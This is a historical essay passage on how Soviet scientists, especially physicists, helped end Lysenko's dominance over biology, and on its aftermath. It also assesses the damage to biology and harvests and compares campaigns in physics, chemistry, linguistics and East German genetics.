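Scientists wrote to the new leaders most often between 1953 and 1955. One told Khrushchev that he had sent him about ten letters in recent years and supposed that none had arrived. Another wrote that after an earlier appeal, a party official had called him in and asked whether he meant to repent. He said no, and a few days later a man from the security ministry took away his personnel file, and he lost his job.

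The letter writers agreed about Lysenko but disagreed about what to do with him. A. M. Emme, who sent the government a 114-page report on biology, wanted a commission of eminent scientists, state security officers and prosecutors to investigate "deception and wrecking". Lyubishchev, the entomologist who had defended statistics, also thought it was time for prosecutors to get involved. The physicist Petr Kapitsa told Khrushchev that scientists had to put science right themselves, through open discussion. Kapitsa's proposal was better. Wrecking was one of the charges on which the police had arrested Vavilov, and a verdict from prosecutors would have left biologists as dependent on the state as before.

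The government appointed a commission early in 1955, without the police. Most of its members were ministers and party officials, and Rychkov describes its decisions as purely declaratory.

Since private letters had achieved so little, the cell biologist Vladimir Aleksandrov, the botanist and plant geneticist Daniil Lebedev and the geneticist Yuri Olenov organised a collective one. On 11 October 1955 they sent the Presidium of the Central Committee (the renamed Politburo) a 21-page memorandum that criticised Lysenko's theories and farm methods and demanded an end to his domination of biology. Borinskaya and colleagues count more than 300 signatories, while Ichikawa gives 297. Groups of physicists, mathematicians and farm scientists also sent supporting statements, which may explain the difference.

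The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, who all later won Nobel Prizes. Yakov Zel'dovich and Yuli Khariton, who worked on nuclear weapons, also signed, as did the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, a leader of the space programme. The government could not easily dismiss such people or accuse them of working for the enemy. Ichikawa also points to the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov, whose two daughters wanted to become biologists. He invited geneticists to a private study circle for their sake, and came to think that rescuing biology was the most urgent task in Soviet science.

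In 1953 Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, which gave physicists a further reason to take an interest in genetics. DNA has two strands whose chemical units pair up in a fixed way, so each strand can serve as a pattern for a new partner. Physicists with no experience of breeding experiments could now see how the hereditary substance that Lysenko denied might copy itself. Borinskaya and colleagues say the discovery made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists.

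The critics also appealed to national interest. In one of the individual letters, Zhebrak told Malenkov that an American book reviewer had rejoiced at the damage Lysenko was doing to Soviet farming, and so to Soviet military and economic strength. This argument was risky for Zhebrak because the press had attacked him in 1947 over his American contacts.

Khrushchev reportedly called the collective letter outrageous. Stoletov, by then a deputy minister of higher education, suggested a broad scientific discussion, which he expected the Michurinists to win. Instead, the discussion brought the letter more support. In 1956 Lysenko resigned as president of the Lenin Academy.

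Lysenko's opponents secured his resignation even though Khrushchev still sympathised with him. They could do so partly because signing a protest had become less dangerous since Stalin's death. But Lysenko remained Khrushchev's personal adviser on farming and director of the Institute of Genetics, and criticising him was still unsafe.

Teaching recovered in some places before the research institutes did. At Leningrad University, two defenders of genetics, Armen Takhtadzhian and Kirill Zavadskii, ran the biology faculty from 1953 to 1955 and brought back colleagues who had lost their posts in 1948. Mikhail Navashin began lecturing there on genetics in 1955. Museum art also changed. The chapter on the Moscow Darwin Museum in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's volume includes work by the artist V. M. Evstaf'ev. According to the volume's list of pictures, he painted Michurin in 1949 and 1955, Kol'tsov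 in 1956 and Vavilov in 1957.

### Laboratories under the protection of physicists

Nuclear weapons gave geneticists a practical argument that Soviet officials could not ignore. Radiation can damage the genes in reproductive cells, and the damage can appear in children who were never exposed. Estimating how much harm a given dose will do to the next generation requires counting mutations, which is impossible under a theory without genes. This harm became an international concern after the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954 exposed people to fallout.

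Soviet scientists learned how little they knew about it in August 1955, when a large Soviet delegation attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Other delegates admired the Soviet nuclear power station, but the Soviet scientists realised that their research was far behind that of the United States and Britain in scale. In June 1956 the Presidium of the USSR Academy of Sciences decided to set up a laboratory for radiation genetics in its Institute of Biophysics. Dubinin, Lysenko's leading opponent, later headed the laboratory.

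In October 1956 Aleksandr Nesmeianov, the Academy's president, stood for re-election as the only candidate. Kapitsa, Tamm and three other leading physicists proposed postponing the vote until February because Dubinin still had no institute and Nesmeianov had no plan for radical change in biology. The Presidium rejected the proposal. Ichikawa, who found the episode in the Presidium's minutes, suggests that the protest may still have had some effect.

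The following March, Kapitsa argued at a Presidium meeting that "the future war would be decided by biologists", because only they could say what a nuclear war would do to people. The Presidium approved a new centre for radiation biology, and a month later the Academy founded an institute under the biochemist Vladimir Engel'gardt. The nuclear industry's directorate helped choose the site and design the buildings. But a year later the institute still lacked proper rooms, and sanitary inspectors repeatedly stopped biologists elsewhere in the Academy from working with isotopes.

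Meanwhile, physical scientists took in individual geneticists. Rapoport, the only defender of genetics in 1948 who never recanted, returned to research at the Institute of Chemical Physics. Its director, Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did not answer to Lysenko.

In April 1957 Lysenko wrote to Nesmeianov that outsiders were running radiation research that belonged in his own Institute of Genetics. He asked for the removal of these "fictitious leaders" and claimed that his staff were already studying radiation successfully on a Michurinist basis. In July 1958, however, the physician Andrei Lebedinskii, who represented the Soviet Union on the United Nations radiation committee, told colleagues that almost all the experimental data on radiation's genetic effects came from Dubinin, two other researchers and their co-workers.

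### Dubinin's institute in Novosibirsk

In 1957 the Academy was also building a Siberian Branch near Novosibirsk, under the mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev. In June it approved an Institute of Cytology and Genetics there, made Dubinin the director, and let him choose his staff and research topics. The institute was planned for more than 400 employees and 5,000 square metres of space, but at the beginning of 1958 it had 101 employees and 400 square metres.

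The Academy's leaders had justified investment in genetics largely by the need to study radiation, but Dubinin used the institute to restore the whole discipline. By December 1958, only two of its 23 laboratories had radiation in their names. The others covered subjects such as nucleic acids, hybrid vigour, animal breeding, cancer cells and viruses.

Lysenko appealed to Khrushchev, and in January 1959 a party commission that included Nuzhdin went to Novosibirsk. According to the stenographic record, which Ichikawa quotes at length, members of the commission complained that the institute followed only one approach to heredity and should make room for a second, even though ten years earlier Lysenko's side had driven genetics out of every laboratory it could reach.

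Lavrent'ev said the branch was short of space and asked the visitors to help people of the other school settle in, but he did not defend genetics on principle. When Mikhail Ol'shanskii, an ally of Lysenko's, called the institute's direction "methodologically incorrect", Lavrent'ev asked whether that applied to its efforts to get more sugar from sugar beet. Ol'shanskii eventually conceded that he did not reject any useful method. Another member of the commission asked for practical results as soon as possible, and Dubinin thanked him for not supporting closure.

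Later in 1959 Khrushchev condemned Dubinin before the Central Committee. Dubinin lost the directorship, but the institute stayed open, partly because the Siberian Branch had considerable independence even from the Academy's headquarters in Moscow. Rychkov adds that Khrushchev and his colleagues, though well disposed towards Lysenko, were reluctant to settle scientific disputes by direct state intervention. Lysenko's followers kept asking for another intervention like that of August 1948, but did not get one.

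### Wheat under Michurin's name

Some genetics research had never stopped. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had credited his rust-resistant wheat to Michurin in August 1948, later developed high-yielding semi-dwarf wheat, whose short stems can carry heavy ears without falling over, while Lysenko was still in power. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov take his success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had thought.

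Luk'ianenko could work in this way because breeders of both schools crossed plants and selected among the offspring. An official visiting his plots would have seen nothing forbidden, and Luk'ianenko could describe the results in whatever language the ministry preferred. His wheat yielded well, and few officials would ask which theory had produced it. The state's habit of judging science by practice had helped Lysenko greatly in 1931, but here it for once protected a scientist who understood heredity better than Lysenko did.

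A researcher studying chromosomes had no such protection, because the party had declared chromosomes' role in heredity imaginary. Luk'ianenko's success could do little to discredit Lysenko while it was credited to Michurinist biology. Rychkov still describes Luk'ianenko as a follower of Lysenko, and notes that Lysenko's critics attribute Luk'ianenko's achievement to his use of classical genetics.

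### Lysenko's last revival

Khrushchev publicly supported Lysenko again in 1957. In December 1958 *Pravda* attacked *Botanicheskii zhurnal*, and its editors lost their posts. Lysenko served a second term as president of the Lenin Academy from 1961 to 1962.

Lysenko had less control than before, because the state was now funding geneticists as well as his own side. The party's 1961 programme included molecular biology, and in May 1962 the USSR Academy set up a board of 68 members to develop it. Olenov, who had written the 1955 letter with two others, published a book on population genetics that mentioned Engels only once. The American geneticist Michael Lerner reviewed it in *Science* and praised the hundred flowers of Soviet genetics. In his foreword to Medvedev's *The Rise and Fall of T. D. Lysenko*, Lerner says that Medvedev, whom he did not know, then sent him a postcard saying that for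 every flower there were still a hundred weeds. In 1963 Lobashev published the first Soviet genetics textbook since the ban.

In January of that year, the party and the government issued a joint decree on biology and its links with farming. At a meeting on 1 February, the USSR Academy responded by praising the Michurinist direction and adopting 135 research topics, most of them based on Lysenko's doctrines. During four hours of speeches, Keldysh, who had signed the letter of 1955 and was now the Academy's president, said only that biology needed a variety of methods. Kapitsa and Dubinin said nothing. All three were among Lysenko's most determined and best-protected opponents, but they did not challenge a decree that Khrushchev supported.

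Lysenko's opponents had more success when they could vote. In June 1964 Nuzhdin stood for full membership of the USSR Academy, whose members elected newcomers by ballot. Engel'gardt, Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against him. Sakharov blamed Nuzhdin and Lysenko for the "shameful backwardness of Soviet biology", and the assembly rejected Nuzhdin. The government had appointed the new members of the Lenin Academy in 1948, so Lysenko's opponents there had no comparable way to stop him.

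Khrushchev was furious. On 11 July he declared, in words Pollock cites from the archives, that the leadership would break up the Academy of Sciences and send it to hell. The Central Committee removed him in October before he could try, and Lysenko lost the state's support.

Lysenko fell only when Khrushchev did, in 1964, although the other reasons for dropping him were years old. Stalin had received reports of Lysenko's failures by 1952, the structure of DNA had been public since 1953, and the weapons physicists had protested in 1955. Each of these weakened him. A change of leader was not enough by itself, since Lysenko had found a new patron after Stalin died. But in 1964 the new leaders had an alternative ready. Trained geneticists had been sheltered and kept at work in the 1950s, and Soviet biology had an institute in Novosibirsk and a textbook to start from.

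### The inspection of 1965

Officials could now inspect the dairy herd at Gorki Leninskie, and in 1965 they confirmed that the rich milk did not last in Lysenko's later crosses.

Anyone who could see the milk records could have checked this with little new work and no new science. As an illustration, suppose that half-Jersey cows average 4.5 per cent fat and quarter-Jersey cows 4.0, and that individual cows vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With 50 cows in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.08 points. The half-point gap is about six times as large, so a clerk could find it in an afternoon. Yet inspectors did not come until Lysenko's patron had lost power.

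Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics the same year. He kept a laboratory at Gorki Leninskie until he died in 1976.

### What remained after 1965

Genetics returned to the curriculum, and breeders could again base their work on it openly. Rychkov notes, however, that most of Lysenko's supporters kept their jobs. Letting them stay was more humane than what they had done to the geneticists in 1948, and it avoided another purge by decree. But many of them held senior posts, and they continued to lead the Lenin Academy and run departments in agricultural colleges and even some universities, where they trained new supporters. Pavel Lobanov, the deputy minister who had chaired the session of August 1948, was president of the Lenin Academy from 1965 to 1978.

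The party also discouraged people from asking how genetics had come to be suppressed. An unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. An honest history would have had to explain that the Central Committee, which was still in charge of science, had ruled on a question of biology and got it wrong.

The publishing history of Medvedev's book shows how the ban worked. He began writing his account of the affair in 1961 and circulated drafts while Lysenko was still powerful. After Lysenko's fall he expected to publish it, but the authorities first told him to wait because 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, was an unsuitable year for books critical of the regime. The Academy's publishing house then told Lerner, who had offered to translate the manuscript, that it was not publishable in the Soviet Union. Lerner obtained a microfilm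 through unofficial channels and published the book in the United States in 1969.

The authorities then confined Medvedev in a psychiatric hospital, and later barred him from returning home from a research visit to London. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports similar treatment of others who chronicled the affair, including Mark Popovsky, Valery Soyfer and the geneticist Raissa Berg. *Pravda* printed the 1955 letter, with some cuts, on 13 January 1989.

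By then most of the people who had signed it were old or dead, and Lysenko's students had been teaching for decades. One of them, the vegetable grower Petr Kononkov, published a book in 2014 that portrayed Lysenko as a great scientist who had saved the country from famine and called the geneticists national traitors. He took the title, *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies*, from Lysenko's 1948 report, and a Russian Ministry of Culture programme helped pay for the book.

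## The damage to Soviet biology and harvests

Many popular accounts claim the opposite of Kononkov and blame Lysenko for a famine. Neither claim fits the worst Soviet famine, which came before he had much power. He probably did harm farming in later years, but the damage is hard to quantify. The harm to biology is easier to establish, because ministries dismissed people by name and anyone can look up when courses and textbooks stopped appearing.

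### Posts, courses and textbooks

The most reliable figures on the damage are counts of people lost to persecution. Borinskaya and colleagues list at least 48 such losses at Vavilov's plant institute, in a count they describe as incomplete, and compare them with those in all of German biology under the Nazis, who murdered two biologists and dismissed 39 for political or racial reasons. These counts are a fair measure of persecution but don't capture the damage to science well, because a German university that dismissed a geneticist could hire another to teach genetics. Soviet universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers in the autumn of 1948 and also stopped teaching the subject.

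The losses affected far more students than teachers. If each of the 127 teachers would have taught 50 students a year (an invented figure), about 50,000 students had missed their courses by 1956, when genetics laboratories began to reopen.

*Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) draws on conversations Young had in the Soviet Union in 1971 with biologists who had taken refuge in the history of science. Young writes that no genetics textbook came out between 1938 and the early 1960s, and that generations of medical students learned no genetics at all. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, schools and universities still taught genetics until August 1948. They therefore taught it for about ten years without a new textbook, and after 1948 most students were not taught it at all.

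A Soviet doctor who qualified in 1955 had probably never heard a lecture that would let him tell parents their risk of having another child with phenylketonuria. This inherited disease damages a child's brain unless the child keeps to a special diet. If two healthy parents have a child with the disease, each carries one faulty copy of a gene, and their next child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both faulty copies, by the same arithmetic that produces Mendel's 3:1 ratio.

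Levins and Lewontin (1987), in *The Dialectical Biologist*, judge that Lysenko's movement set Soviet genetics back a generation. Both were American Marxist biologists who disliked the usual Western account of the affair, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Their estimate is about right if the measure is training. Someone who entered university at 18 in the autumn of 1948 was 33 when Lobashev's genetics textbook appeared in 1963, and reached 55, a common age for running an institute, in 1985.

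It is less clear how long research stopped. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, all genetic research halted until the mid-1960s, and Gordin's *Lysenko unemployed* dates the state's ban from 1948 to 1965. Not all of it stopped for that long, because Dubinin's institute in Novosibirsk had 23 laboratories by the end of 1958. The loss ranged from about ten years, for geneticists who found a place there, to a career, for those who took up another trade in 1948 and stayed in it.

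A simple count of publications would be a misleading measure of lost research, because Lysenko's institute went on publishing papers about heredity after 1948 and the total might hardly fall. Counting only papers that mention genes would exaggerate the loss, because some breeders did sound work and described it in Michurinist language. A better study would track how often foreign scientists cited Soviet genetics and compare this with Soviet chemistry in the same years, since chemists suffered the same war and isolation without a ban on their subject.

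The damage also spread to other parts of biology. At sessions on physiology, cytology and microbiology in 1950, the USSR Academies of Sciences and Medical Sciences condemned important work. They also celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form out of unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed to have turned viruses into bacteria. Soyfer writes that soil science, statistics, mathematical economics and cybernetics collapsed too, but he blames the party's leaders more than he blames Lysenko. That seems fair, since Lysenko had no authority over economists.

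### The late start in molecular biology

In 1927 Kol'tsov proposed that a chromosome contains a giant molecule, which the cell copies by using the existing one as a pattern. He was right about the copying, but he wrongly thought the molecule was a protein, as most biologists did until the mid-1940s. His students had started with the right question unusually early, but nobody can know whether they would have helped to discover the structure of DNA if Lysenko's side had not taken over his institute.

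In the 1940s Rapoport and Charlotte Auerbach, a geneticist in Edinburgh, independently discovered that certain chemicals cause mutations. Auerbach kept working on the subject and became a leading authority on it, while Rapoport lost ten years of research after the 1948 session. Their careers can be compared closely because they started from nearly the same discovery, though two careers are a very small sample.

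Soviet biologists still received some news from abroad. Young heard that Watson and Crick's paper on DNA had come out in the Soviet Union in an obscure volume on nucleotide chemistry, which sold out immediately. In August 1961, the year Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy for the second time, the American biochemist Marshall Nirenberg announced at a congress in Moscow that he and a colleague had deciphered the first word of the genetic code. But few Soviet biologists had the training to build on these discoveries.

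### Seed, labour and oak trees

The most direct loss to farms from Lysenko's methods was seed. If farms doubled the seed rate on the million hectares that Vavilov reported for 1934, they used an extra 100,000 tonnes of grain, about 0.15 per cent of a national harvest of some 70 million tonnes. Konstantinov's trials suggest that they got almost nothing in return. The lost labour is harder to value, but it may have mattered little because farm workers chilled the seed before the spring sowing, when they had less to do than at harvest.

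Young repeats an estimate that planting trees in clusters wasted a billion roubles. In 1961 the government exchanged ten old roubles for one new one, so the loss differs tenfold depending on whether the estimate uses old or new roubles. The loss also depends on how many oaks survived, which Lysenko's admirers still dispute.

Young also mentions the Virgin Lands campaign, in which Khrushchev had dry steppe ploughed for grain from 1954. Lysenko supported it with a scientific memorandum, and the stagnation of farming after 1958 was one of the main charges against Khrushchev when he was ousted. But Khrushchev was determined to plough the steppe and would have found another scientist to approve it, so Lysenko was responsible for little of that loss.

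### Hybrid maize

Lysenko may have done more harm by keeping farms from methods that worked, such as growing hybrid maize. To produce it, a breeder first fertilises plants with their own pollen for six or seven generations, which gives uniform but stunted lines. Crossing two unrelated lines then gives seed that grows into tall, even, high-yielding plants, largely because each line supplies working copies of genes that are faulty in the other. The vigour fades if farmers sow grain saved from the hybrids, so seed growers have to repeat the cross every year.

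In 1939 Lysenko complained about inbreeding at the Soviet stations, roughly on the grounds that years of work had produced a field of poor plants, which is what hybrid maize breeding does until the inbred lines are crossed. American maize yields more than doubled between the 1930s and 1960 as hybrids spread, though fertiliser and machinery account for part of the gain. Soviet farms took up hybrids on a large scale only from the mid-1950s. Khrushchev, an enthusiast for maize, bought hybrid seed in 1955 from Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer, while still protecting Lysenko.

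Even a modest gain from hybrid maize would have added up. Suppose Soviet farms grew maize on 4 million hectares at 1,000 kilograms per hectare, and hybrid seed would have raised yields by a fifth. A fifteen-year delay would then have meant 800,000 tonnes less maize a year, or 12 million tonnes in all. Vernalization wasted far less seed than that, but farmers could see that loss, unlike the loss of maize that was never grown.

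Lysenko would be responsible for only part of such a loss. Hybrids need a seed industry that delivers fresh seed to farms every spring, and Soviet farms often waited a long time for all kinds of supplies. The war would also have delayed the adoption of hybrids, whatever theory of heredity the state endorsed.

### What wheat yields can show

Scholars disagree about how far Lysenko reduced harvests. Borinskaya and colleagues regard his farm methods as clearly harmful. Morton, in *Soviet Science and Agriculture 1948-1953*, defends the outcome of the 1948 session as a practical decision, because most of those present believed that Michurinist theory would speed up the progress of Soviet farming. Levins and Lewontin compiled wheat yields which, in Young's summary, suggest that Lysenkoism did not harm the country's most important crop. They did not think it had helped either, and wrote that it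 had brought no radical breakthrough in productivity.

Huxley writes in a popular article, without citing a source, that Soviet wheat yields were about two-thirds of European ones in the 1950s and only a third by the 1970s. If these figures are right, much of the gap's widening came after Lysenko's fall, which weakens the case for blaming him. Some of the harm may have appeared late, because new varieties take years to breed and multiply. But farmers in western Europe also had more rain and used far more fertiliser.

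Ploughing the Virgin Lands would have lowered the average Soviet grain yield even if yields on existing fields had not fallen. For example, if a country grows wheat on 60 million hectares at 1,000 kilograms per hectare and then ploughs another 30 million hectares that yield 600, its average falls to about 870. A dry region such as the Canadian prairies would make a fairer comparison for Soviet yields than Europe.

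Measuring Lysenko's effect on harvests requires estimating how much the same collective farms would have harvested, in the same weather and after the same war, if he had stayed at his station in Azerbaijan. Comparing yields before and after the 1948 ban cannot isolate his effect, because farms were still recovering from the war when the ban began. Plant breeding also continued, and Luk'ianenko's wheat raised yields during the years when Lysenko is thought to have lowered them.

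A large loss could also go undetected in the figures. Suppose that free research would have raised yields by an extra 0.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 1964. By 1964 the harvest would have been about 8 per cent higher, which on 80 million tonnes is more than 6 million tonnes a year. Suppose also that weather makes harvests vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. With 17 harvests, the standard error of the yearly trend is about 0.5 per cent, as large as the effect. Levins and Lewontin's figures are therefore good evidence that wheat yields did not collapse, but weak evidence against a slow loss of this kind.

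Comparing communist countries with one another might work better, since they dropped the doctrine at different times. Critics in Hungary began to dismantle Lysenkoism in 1953, while in Romania it lasted until the mid-1960s. A historian would still have to allow for differences in soil, prices and the pace of collectivization.

### Lysenko and the famines

The NESS (2017), an American sceptics' blog, makes a typical version of the charge that Lysenko caused mass starvation. It says his ideas worsened a famine that was already under way, and repeats a claim that most crops grown by his methods died or rotted. It cites *Hungry Ghosts* for that claim and describes it as a book about Lysenko, but Jasper Becker's book of that name is mainly about the Chinese famine of 1958–1961. In Konstantinov's trials, treated wheat yielded about the same as untreated wheat, so the treatment did not usually kill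 the crop.

During the Soviet famine of 1932–1933, Lysenko ran a laboratory in Odessa. He joined the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences in 1934 and became president of the Lenin Academy in 1938. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov trace the food crisis to forced collectivization, crash industrialisation, militarisation and drought.

According to Young, the government wanted so much grain because it needed exports to pay for heavy industry. Stalin spoke of imposing something like a "tribute" on the peasants. Many peasants killed their livestock or destroyed crops in protest. Farms that lost their horses ploughed late and badly. In July 1932 Stalin complained to Lazar Kaganovich, a party secretary, that the farm ministry kept expanding the sown area and neglected cultivation.

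The 1931 order to adopt vernalization connects Lysenko with the famine, but its effect on the harvest would have been small even under very unfavourable assumptions. If farms had treated a million hectares by 1932 and lost the entire crop, the loss at 750 kilograms per hectare would have been 750,000 tonnes, or about 1 per cent of the official harvest of some 70 million. Official figures were probably too high, but halving the harvest only raises the share to 2 per cent. In 1931 the state had taken thirty times as much grain from the farms.

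A more realistic estimate of the loss is the 100,000 tonnes of extra seed, which could have fed half a million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. So the treatment may have caused deaths in some places. But the government exported more than a million tonnes of grain in 1932, so there is no reason to think it would have left the extra seed with hungry villages.

Lysenko's part in the postwar famine is harder to judge. By 1946 he had run the Lenin Academy for eight years, so his influence could have contributed. But the war had stripped the farms of men, horses and tractors, a severe drought struck that year, and the state went on taking grain. Varieties that stood drought better might have saved some of the crop. Vavilov's institute had the seed collection to breed them from but had lost him and nearly all his followers. Harvest totals cannot show how much grain such varieties would have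 added, or how much of it the state would have let the villages keep.

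## Sciences and countries where political control was weaker

By the end of 1948, Soviet officials were preparing to do for physics what the August session had done for biology. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the USSR Academy of Sciences, and Kaftanov, the minister who had ordered the dismissal of biologists, had complained to Malenkov that universities taught physics in isolation from Marxist philosophy. According to *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2025), an organising committee under a deputy minister, Topchiev, held forty meetings. Topchiev wanted a conference on the level of the August session. The organisers set it for March 1949, but the Central Committee's Secretariat postponed it indefinitely, and it never took place.

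The charge against modern physics was "idealism", as it had been against genetics. In a 1909 book that Soviet students still had to read, Lenin had accused some physicists of abandoning belief in a world that exists independently of the mind. His followers found more to object to in later physics. In relativity, two observers moving past each other can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time, and both be right. In Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum theory, it makes no sense to ask where an electron is apart from an experiment that locates it. The Moscow philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov wrote in April 1948 that Bohr's philosophy belonged on the garbage heap, and he was even more hostile to Einstein.

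Some physicists also wanted the conference. According to Kojevnikov, physicists at Moscow University were better at political argument than their more privileged colleagues in the Academy of Sciences, and hoped to make them confess their errors in public.

### Did the bomb save physics?

The usual explanation for the cancellation is the atomic bomb project. In a version Kowalski posted to a physics mailing list, Lavrentii Beria, who supervised the project, suggested a purge of quantum mechanics and relativity to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov. Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design relied on both theories. Beria told Stalin, and the cancellation followed. *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, a popular article from Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso, also describes Kurchatov warning Beria, and adds that the organisers had invited 600 physicists.

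Kowalski took the story from a book by the physicist Kruglyakov, who had heard it from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, and Golovin was describing a conversation between two other people. But the dates fit, since the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949 and March would have been a bad time to condemn its designers for their philosophy. Kurchatov's reply, if he gave it, was a slight exaggeration, because engineers can measure the energy released by a splitting nucleus without accepting Einstein's explanation of its source. Still, the people who could interpret such measurements had trained in both theories, and Beria could not have replaced them in time.

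Kojevnikov found documents in the party archives that suggest a more mundane cause. Dmitrii Shepilov, a senior propaganda official, appears to have quietly persuaded the Secretariat that the organisers had not prepared the conference properly. Sergei Vavilov, who had helped to set up the conference, may have helped him. Pechenkin, writing later, says that no document explains the cancellation.

Both explanations could be true. Officials who knew about the bomb might have welcomed a procedural excuse, and would hardly have mentioned a secret weapon in a memo about a conference. But they also wouldn't have mentioned the bomb if it had played no part, so the omission doesn't settle the matter. On present evidence, Kojevnikov's account is better supported, and the Kurchatov story is a plausible anecdote.

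The evidence that the bomb project protected physicists is firmer for 1952. That June, Maksimov attacked relativity in the navy's newspaper, and a group of prominent nuclear physicists wrote secretly to Beria. The country's main philosophy journal then printed a long article by the theoretician Vladimir Fock against ignorant criticism of physics. It also published a paper by Maksimov, but Pechenkin says that the letter interrupted Maksimov's career and that he published little of importance afterwards. But by then the physicists had delivered a working bomb, which they had not done in March 1949.

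The bomb project did not give physicists political power. Kojevnikov (1999), in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, quotes a letter of October 1945 in which Petr Kapitsa told Stalin that the state would sooner or later have to raise scientists to the rank that patriarchs once held beside the emperor. Stalin let Kapitsa resign from the committee in charge of the bomb. In January 1946, Stalin offered Kurchatov material rewards instead, saying that the state could surely afford country houses and cars for its leading scientists. In March the government raised salaries in all the sciences, including biology. Geneticists therefore benefited too, but many of them lost their posts two years later.

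### What physicists and chemists could give up

The campaigns in physics and chemistry went ahead without a conference like the one in August 1948. Pechenkin finds that nobody went to prison because of them, few senior posts changed hands, and research suffered no considerable damage. He does blame them for encouraging conformism and narrowing the questions that scientists asked.

In chemistry, the target was the theory of resonance. Chemists can draw benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, with alternating single and double bonds in two ways. Neither drawing is right, because all six bonds are alike, so the theory describes the molecule as a combination of the two. Critics objected that this built a real molecule out of imaginary ones. One of them, Chelintsev, was a good chemist who had carried out important syntheses, but that work had evidently not changed his mind about the theory. The theory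 was debated at a four-day conference in June 1951. Its supporters lost part-time jobs, and leading journals stopped printing their articles for a while.

A scientist could often satisfy such critics by changing the commentary and keeping the calculations. The physicist Dmitrii Blokhintsev, who also worked on nuclear weapons, revised his popular textbook on quantum mechanics in 1949. He had followed the view that the theory describes what an observer knows about a particle, but he now wrote that it describes large collections of particles, which exist whether or not anyone observes them. Students went on using the same equations. Geneticists could not make a similar change in 1948, because the party had rejected the gene itself.

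This helps to explain why quantum theory survived, but not why relativity did, since Maksimov rejected Einstein's physics as well as the philosophy. Pechenkin also points to later achievements, such as the hydrogen bomb of 1953 and two Soviet chemists' 1973 prediction of the hollow carbon molecules now called fullerenes. These show that research in the fields continued but, as with wheat yields, they cannot show how much more scientists would have done without interference.

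### Linguistics and physiology in 1950

The party intervened in linguistics as forcefully as in biology, but on the side of the orthodox scholars. Nikolai Marr, an expert on the languages of the Caucasus, had taught that there were many languages at first and that they were merging into one, in stages that matched the development of society. Comparative linguists hold roughly the reverse, and trace Russian, Hindi and English back to a common ancestor. Marr's school took control of the subject around 1930.

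After August 1948, Nikolai Marr's followers in linguistics copied Lysenko. At a meeting that October, one of them even adapted the title of Lysenko's report, speaking "On the Situation in Linguistic Science". During 1949 they drove Viktor Vinogradov, their most senior opponent, to recant and resign as a dean at Moscow University. According to Kojevnikov, the few open dissenters who remained by the beginning of 1950 worked at the edges of the country, mainly in Georgia and Armenia.

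One of them, Arnold Chikobava, had edited a dictionary of Georgian. Georgia's leaders presented it to Stalin in April 1950 and introduced him to Chikobava. Stalin asked Chikobava to write down his objections to Marr, went over the text with him, and had *Pravda* print it on 9 May. For the next few weeks the newspaper carried articles on linguistics every Tuesday, for and against Marr, and readers could not tell which side was right. On 20 June it published an article by Stalin. He admitted that he was not a linguist and denied that language belongs to a social class. He also accused Marr's school of suppressing its critics and wrote that no science could flourish "without a battle of opinions".

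Open disagreement ended with Stalin's article. Three leading Marrists lost their administrative jobs but remained scholars, and Vinogradov took charge of a new, merged institute. Soviet linguists could again do the same comparative work as their foreign colleagues, but they could not take up structuralism, a newer approach, until Khrushchev's time. Stalin had freed linguists from a false theory by the same procedure that had imposed one on biologists, and the result differed because he had listened to a different expert.

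Eight days after Stalin's article, physiologists opened a session of their own. They mostly agreed on theory but fought over which of Ivan Pavlov's pupils followed him most faithfully and should therefore run his institutes. Yuri Zhdanov, who had got into trouble in 1948 for speaking without approval, spent about a year preparing the session and secured Stalin's consent. He later said he had wanted something more reasonable than the August session. Kojevnikov's archival evidence shows that Zhdanov also wanted to end the dominance of Leon Orbeli, who had inherited Pavlov's main institutes. Orbeli's rivals were glad to help. Although Pavlov was a great scientist, making his teaching compulsory did harm. The session also brought physiologists and psychologists outside his tradition under attack, and it left another group with a monopoly.

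### Hans Stubbe's tomatoes

East Germany grew the same crops as its neighbours and its government depended on Moscow, but a geneticist, Hans Stubbe, ran its farm research. Stubbe had lost a post under the Nazis in 1936 and later founded an institute for crop plants, which settled at Gatersleben after the war. He had met Nikolai Vavilov and took Vavilov's institute in Leningrad as one of his models. Gudermann's *Natur nach Maß* ("Nature made to measure") describes Stubbe as president of the German Academy of Agricultural Sciences. This was the East German counterpart of the Lenin Academy, where Lysenko was president.

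Stubbe used tomato mutants to test Lysenko's claim that grafting can mix the heredity of two plants, and his colleague Helmut Böhme ran similar tests on ordinary tomato varieties. Böhme (2012), in *Gedanken zum 100. Geburtstag von Hans Stubbe* ("Thoughts on Hans Stubbe's 100th birthday"), reports that both sets of experiments gave negative results, which the two men published in 1954. A report in 1955 described a re-examination of the claim that winter wheat could turn permanently into spring wheat.

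Mutants suit the grafting test well. Suppose a mutant tomato has yellow fruit because both its copies of a gene are faulty, and a single working copy is enough to make the fruit red. The experimenter grafts a shoot of the mutant onto a red-fruited plant, collects seed from the shoot's yellow fruit and grows it. If the graft has passed on the working gene, or any hereditary influence with the same effect, some of the offspring will have red fruit. The experimenter must also keep out stray pollen, a precaution Lysenko had not mentioned in August 1948.

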